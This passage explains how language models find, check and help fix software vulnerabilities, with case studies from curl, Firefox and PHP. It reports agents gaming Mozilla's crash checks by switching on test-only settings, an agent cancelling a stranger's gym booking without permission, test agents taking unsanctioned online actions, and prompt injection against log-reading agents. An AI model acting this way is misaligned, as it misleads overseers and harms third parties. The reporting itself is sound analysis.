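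Ending the payments may have discouraged people who sent in whatever a chatbot wrote, but it can't be the whole explanation, because other projects saw the same change at about the same time. Willison quotes Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, who said in March that "something happened a month ago, and the world switched". In an informal poll, developers from more than 25 projects told Stenberg that they had seen the change too. Better models are the more likely cause, perhaps along with better scaffolds.

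In October 2026, Stenberg wrote that slop had practically disappeared in the spring. By then curl had received hundreds of reports in a few months, and he thought AI had played some part in all of them. He had publicly ridiculed AI reports a year earlier, which makes his later praise more convincing.

The smaller project rclone, which copies files to and from cloud storage, had a similar experience. Its maintainer, Nick Craig-Wood, said in August that it had received about 20 security disclosures in its first ten years and over 40 in the past month, according to Willison. That is more than 240 times the earlier monthly average. Craig-Wood found something that needed attention in about 75% of them, which is a looser standard than confirming a vulnerability. Handling the reports took a huge amount of his time, even with AI tools to help sort them and draft fixes.

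### A real bug may not be a vulnerability

Curl's 15 to 16% is close to the 15% in the invented example, where all the other reports were worthless. But at curl, an average of about another 43% of reports in 2026 described a real bug that the team didn't consider a vulnerability, so more than half of all reports probably pointed to something real.

Two scans with Anthropic's technology show how much the definition matters. In May, someone with access to Claude Mythos Preview scanned curl and sent Stenberg the results. In November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that examines important open-source projects, sent him a much longer list.

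| Scan of curl | Claimed vulnerabilities | Confirmed by curl | Real bug, but not a vulnerability | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 5 | 36 | 4 |

Of the November claims, 91% identified a real problem, but only 11% were vulnerabilities. Stenberg concluded that the reports were high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. One of the four bad reports had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it described.

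Curl had also begun to apply a stricter standard for vulnerabilities. Models were finding combinations of options that real applications were unlikely to use, and the team increasingly classed the results as ordinary bugs. Some of the 36 might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier. The scanner's 11% therefore depends on curl's policy as well as the scanner's accuracy, so comparing it directly with another project's rate would be misleading.

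The tool can find serious flaws even when few of its reports are confirmed. In September, a member of Anthropic's staff used OSS Scanner to find a memory error that could let a malicious server run code on a user's machine. The report included a full demonstration, and curl's team confirmed the flaw within hours. They rated its severity as high, a rating they had not given since 2023.

Demonstrations like that have become common, and they save the maintainers a lot of work. Stenberg explains in a guide for reporters on daniel.haxx.se that if a report has no test that reproduces the problem, the maintainers have to write one themselves. Writing one used to be a difficult part of the reporter's job, but he says it now takes a prompt or two.

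Checking has still become harder for the team as a whole, because it receives many more reports and each is hundreds of lines long. Stenberg says the team refused all vulnerability reports throughout July 2026 so that its members could recover. In late October, it began handling less serious reports in public, partly in the hope that outsiders would help assess them.

### What a crash proves

The clearest case of an automatic check comes from Firefox. Carlini said on Security Cryptography Whatever that his team sent Mozilla 122 inputs that crashed the browser and that Mozilla confirmed all of them as bugs. Mozilla judged about 22 of them (roughly 18%) serious enough for a CVE, an identifier in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

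The check uses a version of the program that stops and reports an error when it misuses memory. The model proposes an input, and the scaffold runs a separate copy of the program, which the model has not touched, on that input. If the copy reports memory misuse, the error is real, regardless of what the model wrote about it.

A perfect record under such a check is therefore weak evidence that the model has good judgement. A model that guessed wrong 99 times out of 100 could have the same record, because the check would discard its wrong guesses. It would need many more attempts, but it can make them without tiring.

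According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, published in May 2026, Mozilla first had models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 read high-risk code, but they raised too many false alarms to be practical on a large scale. Its later scaffold added a check by having the model write and run test cases, so it could discard suspected bugs it couldn't reproduce.

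That removed nearly all the false reports. In Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox*, Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead said there were fewer than 15 in total. Even if all of them came from the search that found the 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, at most about 5% of that search's reports were false. Grinstead added that this reliability depends on a clearly defined test of success, and that memory errors are especially easy to test for.

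Most of the remaining false reports came from an agent changing the test conditions, for instance by switching on a setting meant only for testing. The crash was real, but an attacker couldn't have caused it in an ordinary browser. Mozilla told its agents to keep working until they triggered the alarm, and that persistence makes such loopholes matter more. If a check wrongly accepts one bad attempt in 1,000, an agent that makes 5,000 independent attempts on a harmless file will almost certainly get a false report through. Mozilla closed each loophole when it found one.

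A crash can also mislead when it exposes a flaw that nobody could reach from outside. In Carlini's earlier work with test programs written for fuzzers, the model often crashed a function by feeding it data that the real software would never pass to it. Similarly, a researcher once correctly identified a dangerous mistake in a curl feature, but the feature was broken for other reasons. The code never got as far as the mistake, so it did no harm, and the team deleted the feature.

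A crash also doesn't show that an attacker could do anything worse. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 Firefox vulnerabilities as high-severity, but it bases this rating on the type of crash and usually doesn't build an exploit to check. It assumes that somebody who tried hard enough could exploit any of them, and prefers to spend its time finding and fixing more. That is a sensible policy for a browser, but it means that "high-severity" describes a suspected danger. In most cases, an attacker would need to combine several such bugs to get through Firefox's layers of defence.

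### The model or the scaffold?

Mozilla attributes its progress to more capable models and better ways of using them, but it has not measured the two effects separately. The early trials used weak models that only read code, while the later ones used strong models in a scaffold that also let them run it. Either change might have removed many of the false reports. To separate the effects, Mozilla would have to test an old model in the new scaffold and a new model without it.

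Besides the 271 vulnerabilities, Mozilla fixed 111 security bugs in April that its staff had found in other ways or fixed in other releases. Other models in the same scaffold found about a third of these, so the scaffold was useful with more than one model. But the number of bugs each model found also depended on how long Mozilla ran it and which parts of Firefox other searches had already covered.

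Carlini's account suggests that the model matters more than the scaffold for finding flaws. He says useful results used to require elaborate scaffolding, but a very simple script is now often enough. The scaffold probably matters more for accuracy, at least with memory errors, because it runs the check that throws out the model's mistakes. Mozilla's low rate of false reports therefore doesn't prove the model's expertise, because it results from that check.

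### When nothing crashes

Memory errors are easy to check because they break rules that apply to every program, such as not reading memory after freeing it. Many other flaws are harder to check because they depend on what a particular program is meant to allow.

One vulnerability that curl fixed in October let a server overwrite a file on the user's computer, even though the user had chosen an option that, according to the documentation, protects existing files. Curl's vulnerability record describes this mismatch. Download tools often should overwrite files. A computer can test whether the file changed, but somebody has to know the option's documented behavior to see that the change is wrong.

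Documentation can also show that odd behaviour is not a flaw. Three of the five vulnerabilities the model reported in the May scan were shortcomings that curl's documentation already described. The model correctly identified what the program did but wrongly classified it as a flaw.

Such cases make up most of curl's vulnerabilities. The team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, and Stenberg thinks that a programming language with built-in memory protection would probably have prevented only 14 of them, or 17%. The memory alarm that worked so well on Firefox would therefore help little with most of the other 67, although a few of those also cause crashes.

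A model can check code against written descriptions of what it should do. Stenberg has praised AI tools for noticing when a comment disagrees with the code beneath it, or when curl departs from the published rules for a network protocol. These checks make good use of broad knowledge, and they work for platforms and settings that the curl team can't easily test. They work less well when nobody has written down what the code should do, or when the question is whether a flaw is serious enough to count. Stenberg says AI tools are still bad at judging this, and that human reporters are too.

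A working exploit can sometimes show that a report is right. Carlini's team asked Claude Opus 4.6 to examine Ghost, a program for running websites that had never had a critical vulnerability on its public record. The model found a way for a stranger to become an administrator and take over a site, and it wrote an exploit that did so. Anyone can tell without reading the documentation that a stranger shouldn't be able to do this. But an exploit is this convincing only when the result is plainly forbidden. In the Stanford-led study, where the agents had to judge many kinds of result for themselves, two of the best agent's eleven reports were false.

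### Can one model check another?

Carlini relies on his second round for flaws that have no clean automatic check. In that round, another copy of the model tests each report and ranks it by severity. Carlini's team then reviews the most serious reports by hand, because he is "still very paranoid the model is just going to lie to me". He expects people to rely on models for more of this checking as the models improve.

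This works better when the two copies make different mistakes. In the invented example, with 90 true and 495 false reports, a reviewing model that accepts 90% of true reports and rejects 90% of false ones would leave 81 true and about 50 false, so 62% would be right. A second, equally accurate review with independent errors would raise that to 94%.

Now suppose 50 of the false reports rest on a misunderstanding that every copy of the model shares, so no copy rejects them. Two reviews then leave about 73 true and 54 false reports, and only 57% of those are right. Further reviews can't remove the 50, but each one would reject some more of the true reports.

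The May scan of curl suggests that shared mistakes are a real problem. According to its methodology note, a person steered the analysis, several agents read files in parallel, and the main session then rechecked every candidate against the source code. The report called the five remaining candidates "confirmed", but curl's team accepted only one as a vulnerability. The main mistake was about the guarantees curl's users are given, and rereading the code could not correct it. But five reports are a very small sample, and the recheck may have removed many worse ones. The report also described about twenty ordinary bugs, with hardly any false alarms.

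A second copy of the model is most useful as a reviewer when it has something the first one lacked. In Carlini's work, that is often a clean installation, without any bypass the first copy created by accident. It could also be the project's documentation or a list of its past decisions. The reviewer could also be a different model trained by another company. A reviewer that has only the same code and assumptions adds much less.

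People and models can also check each other. Stenberg finds human reviewers much better than AI ones at judging changes to curl's code. But when people have no more objections to a complicated change, AI reviewers often find another problem or two, and most of these are worth fixing.

### The flaws that models miss

Precision, the share of reports that are right, doesn't measure how many flaws went unreported. In the example with an automatic check, 94% of the 77 reports were right, but 28 of the program's 100 flaws went unreported. The model overlooked 10 of them and failed to demonstrate the other 18. *Recall* is the share of all real flaws that a search finds. It can't be calculated from the reports alone, because that requires knowing how many flaws there were.

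The May scan of curl missed some memory-safety vulnerabilities. It covered about 178,000 lines of code and reported none, but in the following months the project published at least three memory errors that affected the releases both before and after the scan. These errors were almost certainly in the code that the model examined. One was in the handling of FTP, an old file-transfer system, which the scan's report listed as covered in "full depth". Another, described in curl's *CVE-2026-18924*, was in a little-used feature of the web protocol HTTP/2. A member of Anthropic's staff found the third with Claude. All three were low severity.

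SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* reports that when Stenberg first published the scan's result, many in the industry attributed it to curl's strong security, while he thought the claims made for the model were mostly marketing. Curl is unusually well tested, but it still had many flaws. *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the next release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, one of them 25 years old. The two releases after that fixed another 9 and 22. Some of these 49 flaws may have entered the code after the scan, but many were years old.

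Mythos Preview's result came from a single first scan, run by somebody outside the curl team, so it doesn't show that the model is bad at finding bugs. A longer campaign would probably have found more. Engineers at AISLE used their AI tools on curl for about a year and found 35 vulnerabilities, more than any other group or person. One clean report from a strong model is therefore poor evidence that a program is safe, even when the model has read every file.

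One way to measure recall is to plant flaws and count how many a tool finds. The organisers of AIxCC, a contest for automated bug-finding systems, did this with curl and other programs in 2025. Stenberg found the flaws planted in curl rather straightforward. Three were nearly the same mistake, in code for network protocols that the organisers had invented. A tool could find every planted flaw and still miss the flaws that have survived in curl for decades. Putting old flaws back into the code would be more realistic, but a model may remember them from its training data.

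Another method, borrowed from counting wild animals, estimates how many flaws were missed by comparing two independent searches. Suppose one finds 40 flaws, the other finds 50, and 20 are the same. The second search found half of the flaws that the first one did, so if it found half of all flaws, there are about 100 in total, and 30 remain after both searches. In practice, both searches tend to find the easy flaws, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. This is especially likely with two runs of the same model, since both will miss any flaw that the model can't recognise.

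An agent's logs can provide some further evidence about whether software is safe. In Mozilla's logs, the model repeatedly tried a method of escape that had worked for outside researchers in earlier years, but it failed because Mozilla had since redesigned that part of Firefox. A failed attack on a known weak point is better evidence of safety than a report that lists no bugs, but it covers only the attacks the model tried.

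## Which parts of security work need something else?

A confirmed vulnerability stays dangerous until somebody writes a fix and the people who run the software install it. Somebody also has to watch for attacks in the meantime and decide which risks matter most. Whether tirelessness or broad knowledge helps depends on what limits each task.

### Repair

Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Language models did much of the searching, but Mozilla writes that every bug "requires care and attention to properly fix". More than 100 people contributed code to the effort, and others sorted reports, tested fixes and managed the releases. People worked long days for months to keep up with the models.

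Mozilla had enough programmers to do this, but the PHP project, which maintains the programming language behind about 70% of websites, did not. Its developers also faced a harder choice. In 2024, a developer fixing something else saw the first signs of a flaw in how PHP behaves when it runs out of memory, though nobody knew how to exploit it. According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the security team worked out several possible fixes, each with a serious drawback. One might break existing programs, another might give attackers a new way to take websites offline, and another would require changes to many add-ons that other people maintain. The team decided by consensus and couldn't agree, so work stalled and restarted over many months.

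On 11 August 2026, the security firm Calif reported a working attack and OpenAI reported the same underlying problem. Fixing it then became the top priority for the foundation's security staff, who eventually worked through weekends. PHP released the fix on 21 October, 71 days after Calif's report. The foundation calls the earlier delay a "structural failure" and blames the way the team made decisions and its lack of resources.

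Wiz, another company that reported the problem, gives a different start date for the repair. According to its timeline, which Willison reproduces, PHP acknowledged Wiz's reports and began a coordinated fix on 21 September. The two accounts may describe different stages of the work.

A model could probably have drafted all the competing repairs in a day. It might also have done the dull work of testing each one against thousands of public add-ons, which would have given the team better evidence. But somebody would still have had to decide whose programs to break, and tirelessness and broad knowledge can only clarify the consequences of such a choice.

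In November, PHP fixed seven more critical vulnerabilities, including one left by an incomplete October fix (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

The number of changes became a problem for the developers of PostgreSQL, a widely used database system. Between 8 April and 25 September 2026, they made 1,169 changes to the version they were about to release, compared with 724 in the same period of 2025. They also made 433 changes to the previous version, up from 248. In *Postgres 19 is late, and it's AI's fault*, Haas (2026), one of the developers who approve changes to PostgreSQL, attributes the increase mainly to people finding bugs with language models. His figures cover bugs of every kind, not only security flaws.

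The developers had therefore become much more productive, at least by number of changes, but they still withdrew three large features late in testing and released the new version about two months late. Haas says models have made bugs vastly easier to find and also easier to fix, but "not to the same degree".

A backlog can build up if models increase the number of reports more than the number of fixes. Suppose a team receives 20 valid reports a month and can fix 25. If models raise those numbers to 60 and 50, the team can fix twice as many as before, but its backlog grows by ten reports a month.

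### What models add to a fix

PHP's security team uses Daybreak Red, an OpenAI service for approved defenders, to test whether a reported attack works and has the effect the reporter describes. The service also groups reports with the same underlying cause, so the team doesn't investigate one flaw several times. But a person sets the severity and writes or reviews every patch, according to *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026). This is the team's policy, so it doesn't show that a model couldn't do those jobs.

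Willison describes a closer partnership on Datasette, his open-source tool for publishing data. He and another developer, Alex Garcia, had three models audit the software, then spent almost a week fixing the flaws. For most flaws, one developer produced an automated test that exposed the problem and the other produced the fix, and their agents ran different models. Two people therefore examined each of these flaws, so they were more likely to notice a misunderstanding by one person or model.

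A test like this is a good start, because it should fail before the repair and pass afterwards. But a repair is harder to check than a discovery. One crashing input proves that a memory error exists. To be sure of the fix, a programmer needs to know that no other input triggers the same error and that everything users rely on still works, which no short test can fully establish.

A bad repair can be worse than none. Ciocarlie and colleagues describe a program that would have crashed during an attack, but that a hasty repair keeps running, so the attacker can get past a permission check. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (April 2026), Schneier doubted that models would patch flaws as easily as they find them, because patching often requires a fuller understanding of the system and more testing. PostgreSQL's experience since then fits his view.

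Tireless models could help more with some of the routine work around a fix. For example, GitHub assigns public identifiers to many of the vulnerabilities in the open-source projects it hosts. In August, the maintainer of rclone said this used to take two or three days but had grown to three or four weeks. He had to publish fixes before their identifiers were ready.

### Watching for attacks and investigating them

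Security monitoring seems the best use for a worker that doesn't tire, since human analysts face more alerts than they can examine. Ciocarlie and colleagues list the obstacles that have held back various kinds of defensive work. The table below covers six of these kinds of work and sorts their obstacles by whether tirelessness and broad knowledge should help.

| Work | Obstacles that stamina should reduce | Obstacles that broad knowledge should reduce | Obstacles that neither should reduce |
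|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing an attack afterwards | human effort, complexity | complexity | none |
| Detecting attacks as they happen | human effort, complexity | complexity | need for speed |
| Spotting people who misuse their access | human effort, complexity | complexity, need for tailored solutions | need for speed |
| Working out who was behind an attack | human effort, complexity | complexity, scarce expertise, need for tailored solutions | none |
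| Repairing a system during an attack | complexity | complexity, need for tailored solutions | need for speed |
| Running decoy systems that adapt to attackers | none | need for tailored solutions | need for speed |

Of the sixteen kinds of work that Ciocarlie and colleagues discuss, reconstructing an attack fits stamina best, because stamina should reduce both of its obstacles. Software can record which files a program opened, which user started it and which machines it contacted. An investigator follows these links backwards to find how the attacker got in, and forwards to find what the attacker reached. The records are enormous, but the attack is usually over, so there is more time to check the answer.

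Working out who was responsible for an attack depends more on broad knowledge. The same analyst may need to understand malicious software, a foreign language and the politics of a region. But attackers plant misleading clues and borrow each other's tools, so even an analyst who knows many tools may recognise one and blame the wrong group.

Live monitoring involves the most data. Ciocarlie and colleagues cite event streams of hundreds of millions of records a day. They argue that agents could pick out the small fraction that needs attention and explain why it is suspicious, but they report no trial comparing agents with analysts on the same alerts.

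Agents could be valuable even if they make many mistakes. Suppose a company gets 20,000 alerts a week, two of which come from real attacks, and its analysts have time to examine 2,000. If they choose at random, they will see about 10 of the year's 104 attacks. Now suppose an agent reads every alert and passes on 90% of the attacks and 1% of the harmless alerts. The analysts then have only about 200 alerts a week to examine, and over the year they see about 94 of the attacks.

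Real analysts don't choose at random, so the agent's true advantage would be smaller. A useful trial would give analysts the same alerts with and without an agent, then measure both the attacks they missed and the time they saved. Time alone would be a poor measure because dismissing every alert would be the fastest way to clear the queue.

In the example, the agent also discards about ten attacks a year, and its consistency could make these errors more dangerous. If many companies use the same agent, an attacker who learns what it ignores can use that knowledge against all of them. Human analysts miss things too, but their mistakes are harder to predict.

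Attackers can also try to influence the agent directly, because the records it reads contain text they wrote. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in that text, hoping a model will follow them. An agent that reads logs tirelessly gives attackers more chances to do this. Schneier lists manipulation of defensive AI among the biggest unknowns in computer security, and isn't sure anyone will ever solve the problem.

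Responding to an attack also requires speed. An agent can act within seconds, while the attack is still unfolding, but it can also do harm. Disconnecting a server to stop a thief may keep a hospital from admitting patients. If the agent in the example disconnected a machine every time it raised an alarm, it would do so needlessly about 200 times a week, which might hurt the company more than the attacks. An agent can safely do more on its own when its actions are easy to undo, such as saving a copy of the records before an attacker deletes them.

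### Deciding what matters and what is allowed

A few days after the October release, the PHP Foundation announced a third related flaw. It decided to leave the fix for a routine release because an attack would require "a very unlikely combination" of settings, according to *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix* (Constantin, 2026). A model could help estimate how many websites use that combination. Whether that number is small enough to justify waiting also depends on how much harm a hurried update might do and who would suffer if the estimate were wrong.

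Nearly every report requires similar decisions. PHP's published policy excludes several kinds of problem from its definition of a vulnerability, including some that arise only in builds of PHP that nobody uses in production. Daubois says that reporters most often neglect to explain what an attacker would gain, which determines how serious a flaw is. Broad knowledge helps a model describe typical uses of a program, but somebody has to write the policy and take responsibility for it.

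Skilled attackers also need judgement. In September, Calif demonstrated a worm that copied itself from device to device through calls on the messaging app WeChat. Working with AI, the team took about two days to find the flaw and write the first exploit, and another week to build the worm. Calif said AI could already do most of this work, but that its staff had decided what to attack and how to run the tests without causing harm. This is Calif's own account, but the company had little reason to understate its staff's contribution.

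Permission separates a penetration test from a crime. An agent may be able to test a system but not recognise that it needs permission. Willison quotes an agent that was using a gym's booking website for its user. It found that the site would let it cancel other people's reservations, tried this on someone ahead of the user on a waiting list, and reported that the user had moved up a place. A professional tester would have asked the gym first, or used a made-up customer.

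Persistence gives an agent more opportunities to make such mistakes. Suppose each action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking a rule. An agent that gives up after 20 actions breaks a rule in about 2% of its runs, while an agent that takes 1,000 actions does so in about 63%. According to Willison, AISI reported that its test agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 19 of 122 attempts in July 2026. This is evidence that persistence can make poor judgement more harmful.

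Some rules don't have to depend on an agent's judgement. For example, whoever runs a penetration test can block the agent from connecting to any machine outside the agreed scope. But the client and the tester still have to agree on the scope, and they may not know in advance which machines belong to somebody else.

### Hardware

A chip can leak its secret key even if its encryption is mathematically secure. The time it takes to encrypt a message, the power it uses or the radio signals it gives off may depend slightly on the key. In a *side-channel attack*, an attacker measures these effects and uses them to work out the key.

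Axel York Poschmann argues in TechRadar's *AI is changing security testing, but not all vulnerabilities are created equal* that testing for side-channel leaks will still need specialists. He says models are good at connecting facts across huge amounts of code, whereas side-channel work involves a narrow mathematical problem, careful measurements and statistics. He expects AI to speed up parts of the job but improve it only gradually. Poschmann is a vice president at PQShield, which sells cryptographic technology, so he has an interest in this expertise staying valuable. He gives no measurements of how well models do the work.

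His argument is strongest for the physical work. Somebody has to get the device, sometimes open it, and place a probe where it will pick up a useful signal. A language model can advise on this, but it needs a person or a robot to do it.

Patience helps once the equipment is running, but laboratories already automate the repetitive work. Averaging repeated measurements reduces random noise by a factor of the square root of their number, so taking a hundred times as many makes the noise ten times smaller. An ordinary computer can collect them all night, much as a fuzzer can keep testing software.

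The analysis may be easier to automate than Poschmann suggests. It uses mathematics and statistics, and the attacks on encryption described earlier show that models can do original work in closely related fields. Success is also easy to check, because the right key can be used to decrypt a message. A model given good measurements might therefore do much of the analysis while the specialist does the lab work.

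### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

Attackers and defenders can both use a tireless model with broad knowledge. Mozilla thinks making flaws easier to find helps defenders most, because attackers have long benefited from flaws that took experts months to uncover. It also plans to have models examine each change to Firefox as programmers submit it, which would catch some flaws before they reach users.

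Schneier likewise expects new software to favour defenders, if models get better at writing and repairing code. When a defender fixes a flaw, attackers can never again use it on a machine that has the fix. But many older products, such as security cameras and factory equipment, have no team to update them, and some can't be updated at all. A model that finds a flaw in one of these may help only attackers, unless the owner can block the attack some other way or disconnect the device.

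In April, Schneier did not yet know how well models would find flaws in commercial programs without their source code, but he expected them to become good at it soon. In the later tests on Windows components, the best model found 116 bugs without source code, which suggests he was right. This ability helps attackers examine products whose makers keep the code private.

How fast people install fixes matters because publishing a fix can reveal the flaw. Willison reports that Anil Madhavapeddy, who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, saw automated probes of a website within about ten minutes of developers publishing a fix. The probes suggest that somebody was using software to watch for new fixes, though a probe isn't a successful attack.

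Suppose 1,000 websites use the same program and half of them install a fix within a week, at a steady pace. Attackers who need a week to learn the flaw from the fix can still attack about 500 websites, while attackers who need ten minutes can attack nearly all 1,000. Finding the flaw faster doesn't help those websites unless their owners also install the fix faster.

The PHP Foundation tried to reduce this danger by giving large hosting companies the fix before the public release. The flaws stayed largely secret until two days before the planned date, when their identifiers leaked and the project moved the release forward by a day. Calif then mistakenly published a video of its attack, which helped other people develop their own. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, reports that the expected mass attacks didn't come at first, partly because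 the flaws were hard to exploit, but many servers remained unpatched.

Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit PHP four days before the public fix was released, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), so some attackers didn't need the fix to find a way in. On release day, people who ran servers had to work out whether they used PHP, where to get the update and how to tell whether it had installed. A model with access to a company's systems could help answer these questions quickly, so defenders can use models to reduce some of the delay in patching. Large organisations also often delay updates for fear of breaking something, so Schneier suggests having AI test updates on a copy of a company's systems.

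The number of fixes is also growing. WeLiveSecurity, a news site run by the security company ESET, reports that Microsoft's monthly security updates covered 118 vulnerabilities in May 2026 and 622 in July. The monthly totals may not be strictly comparable, because only 208 of June's 571 vulnerabilities were in Microsoft's own products. Even so, a company that tests every update before installing it now has much more to test.

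Results from Yan Shoshitaishvili's team at Arizona State University suggest that the flood is not close to ending, though some people hope it will stop because software contains a limited number of flaws. WeLiveSecurity raises that possibility in an article about Shoshitaishvili's talk at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. His team compared its work with the 479 vulnerabilities that Claude Mythos had reportedly found in Linux. Using older GPT models, the team first found about 300 flaws. It found around 600 after improving the procedure the models followed, and around 1,000 after training them on the characteristics of past vulnerabilities.

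As with earlier tools such as fuzzers, each improved method found flaws that the previous one had missed. The team also found flaws faster than it could report them, because it wanted each report to include detailed research and a proposed fix. WeLiveSecurity doesn't report how many of the 1,000 have been confirmed by Linux's developers.

New code also adds new flaws. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, its programmers add 50 a year, and defenders find and fix 20% of the total each year. The number will fall until it reaches 250, where defenders fix 50 flaws a year, as many as programmers add. If defenders fix 50% a year instead, it will fall to 100. To get close to zero, programmers would have to stop adding flaws, for example by having models check new code before release.

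Schneier expects the flaws that remain to be subtle and more valuable to attackers, who may use each one sparingly to keep it secret. He also expects attackers to put more effort into deceiving people and stealing passwords. AI already helps them do that by imitating the voices and faces of people their victims trust.
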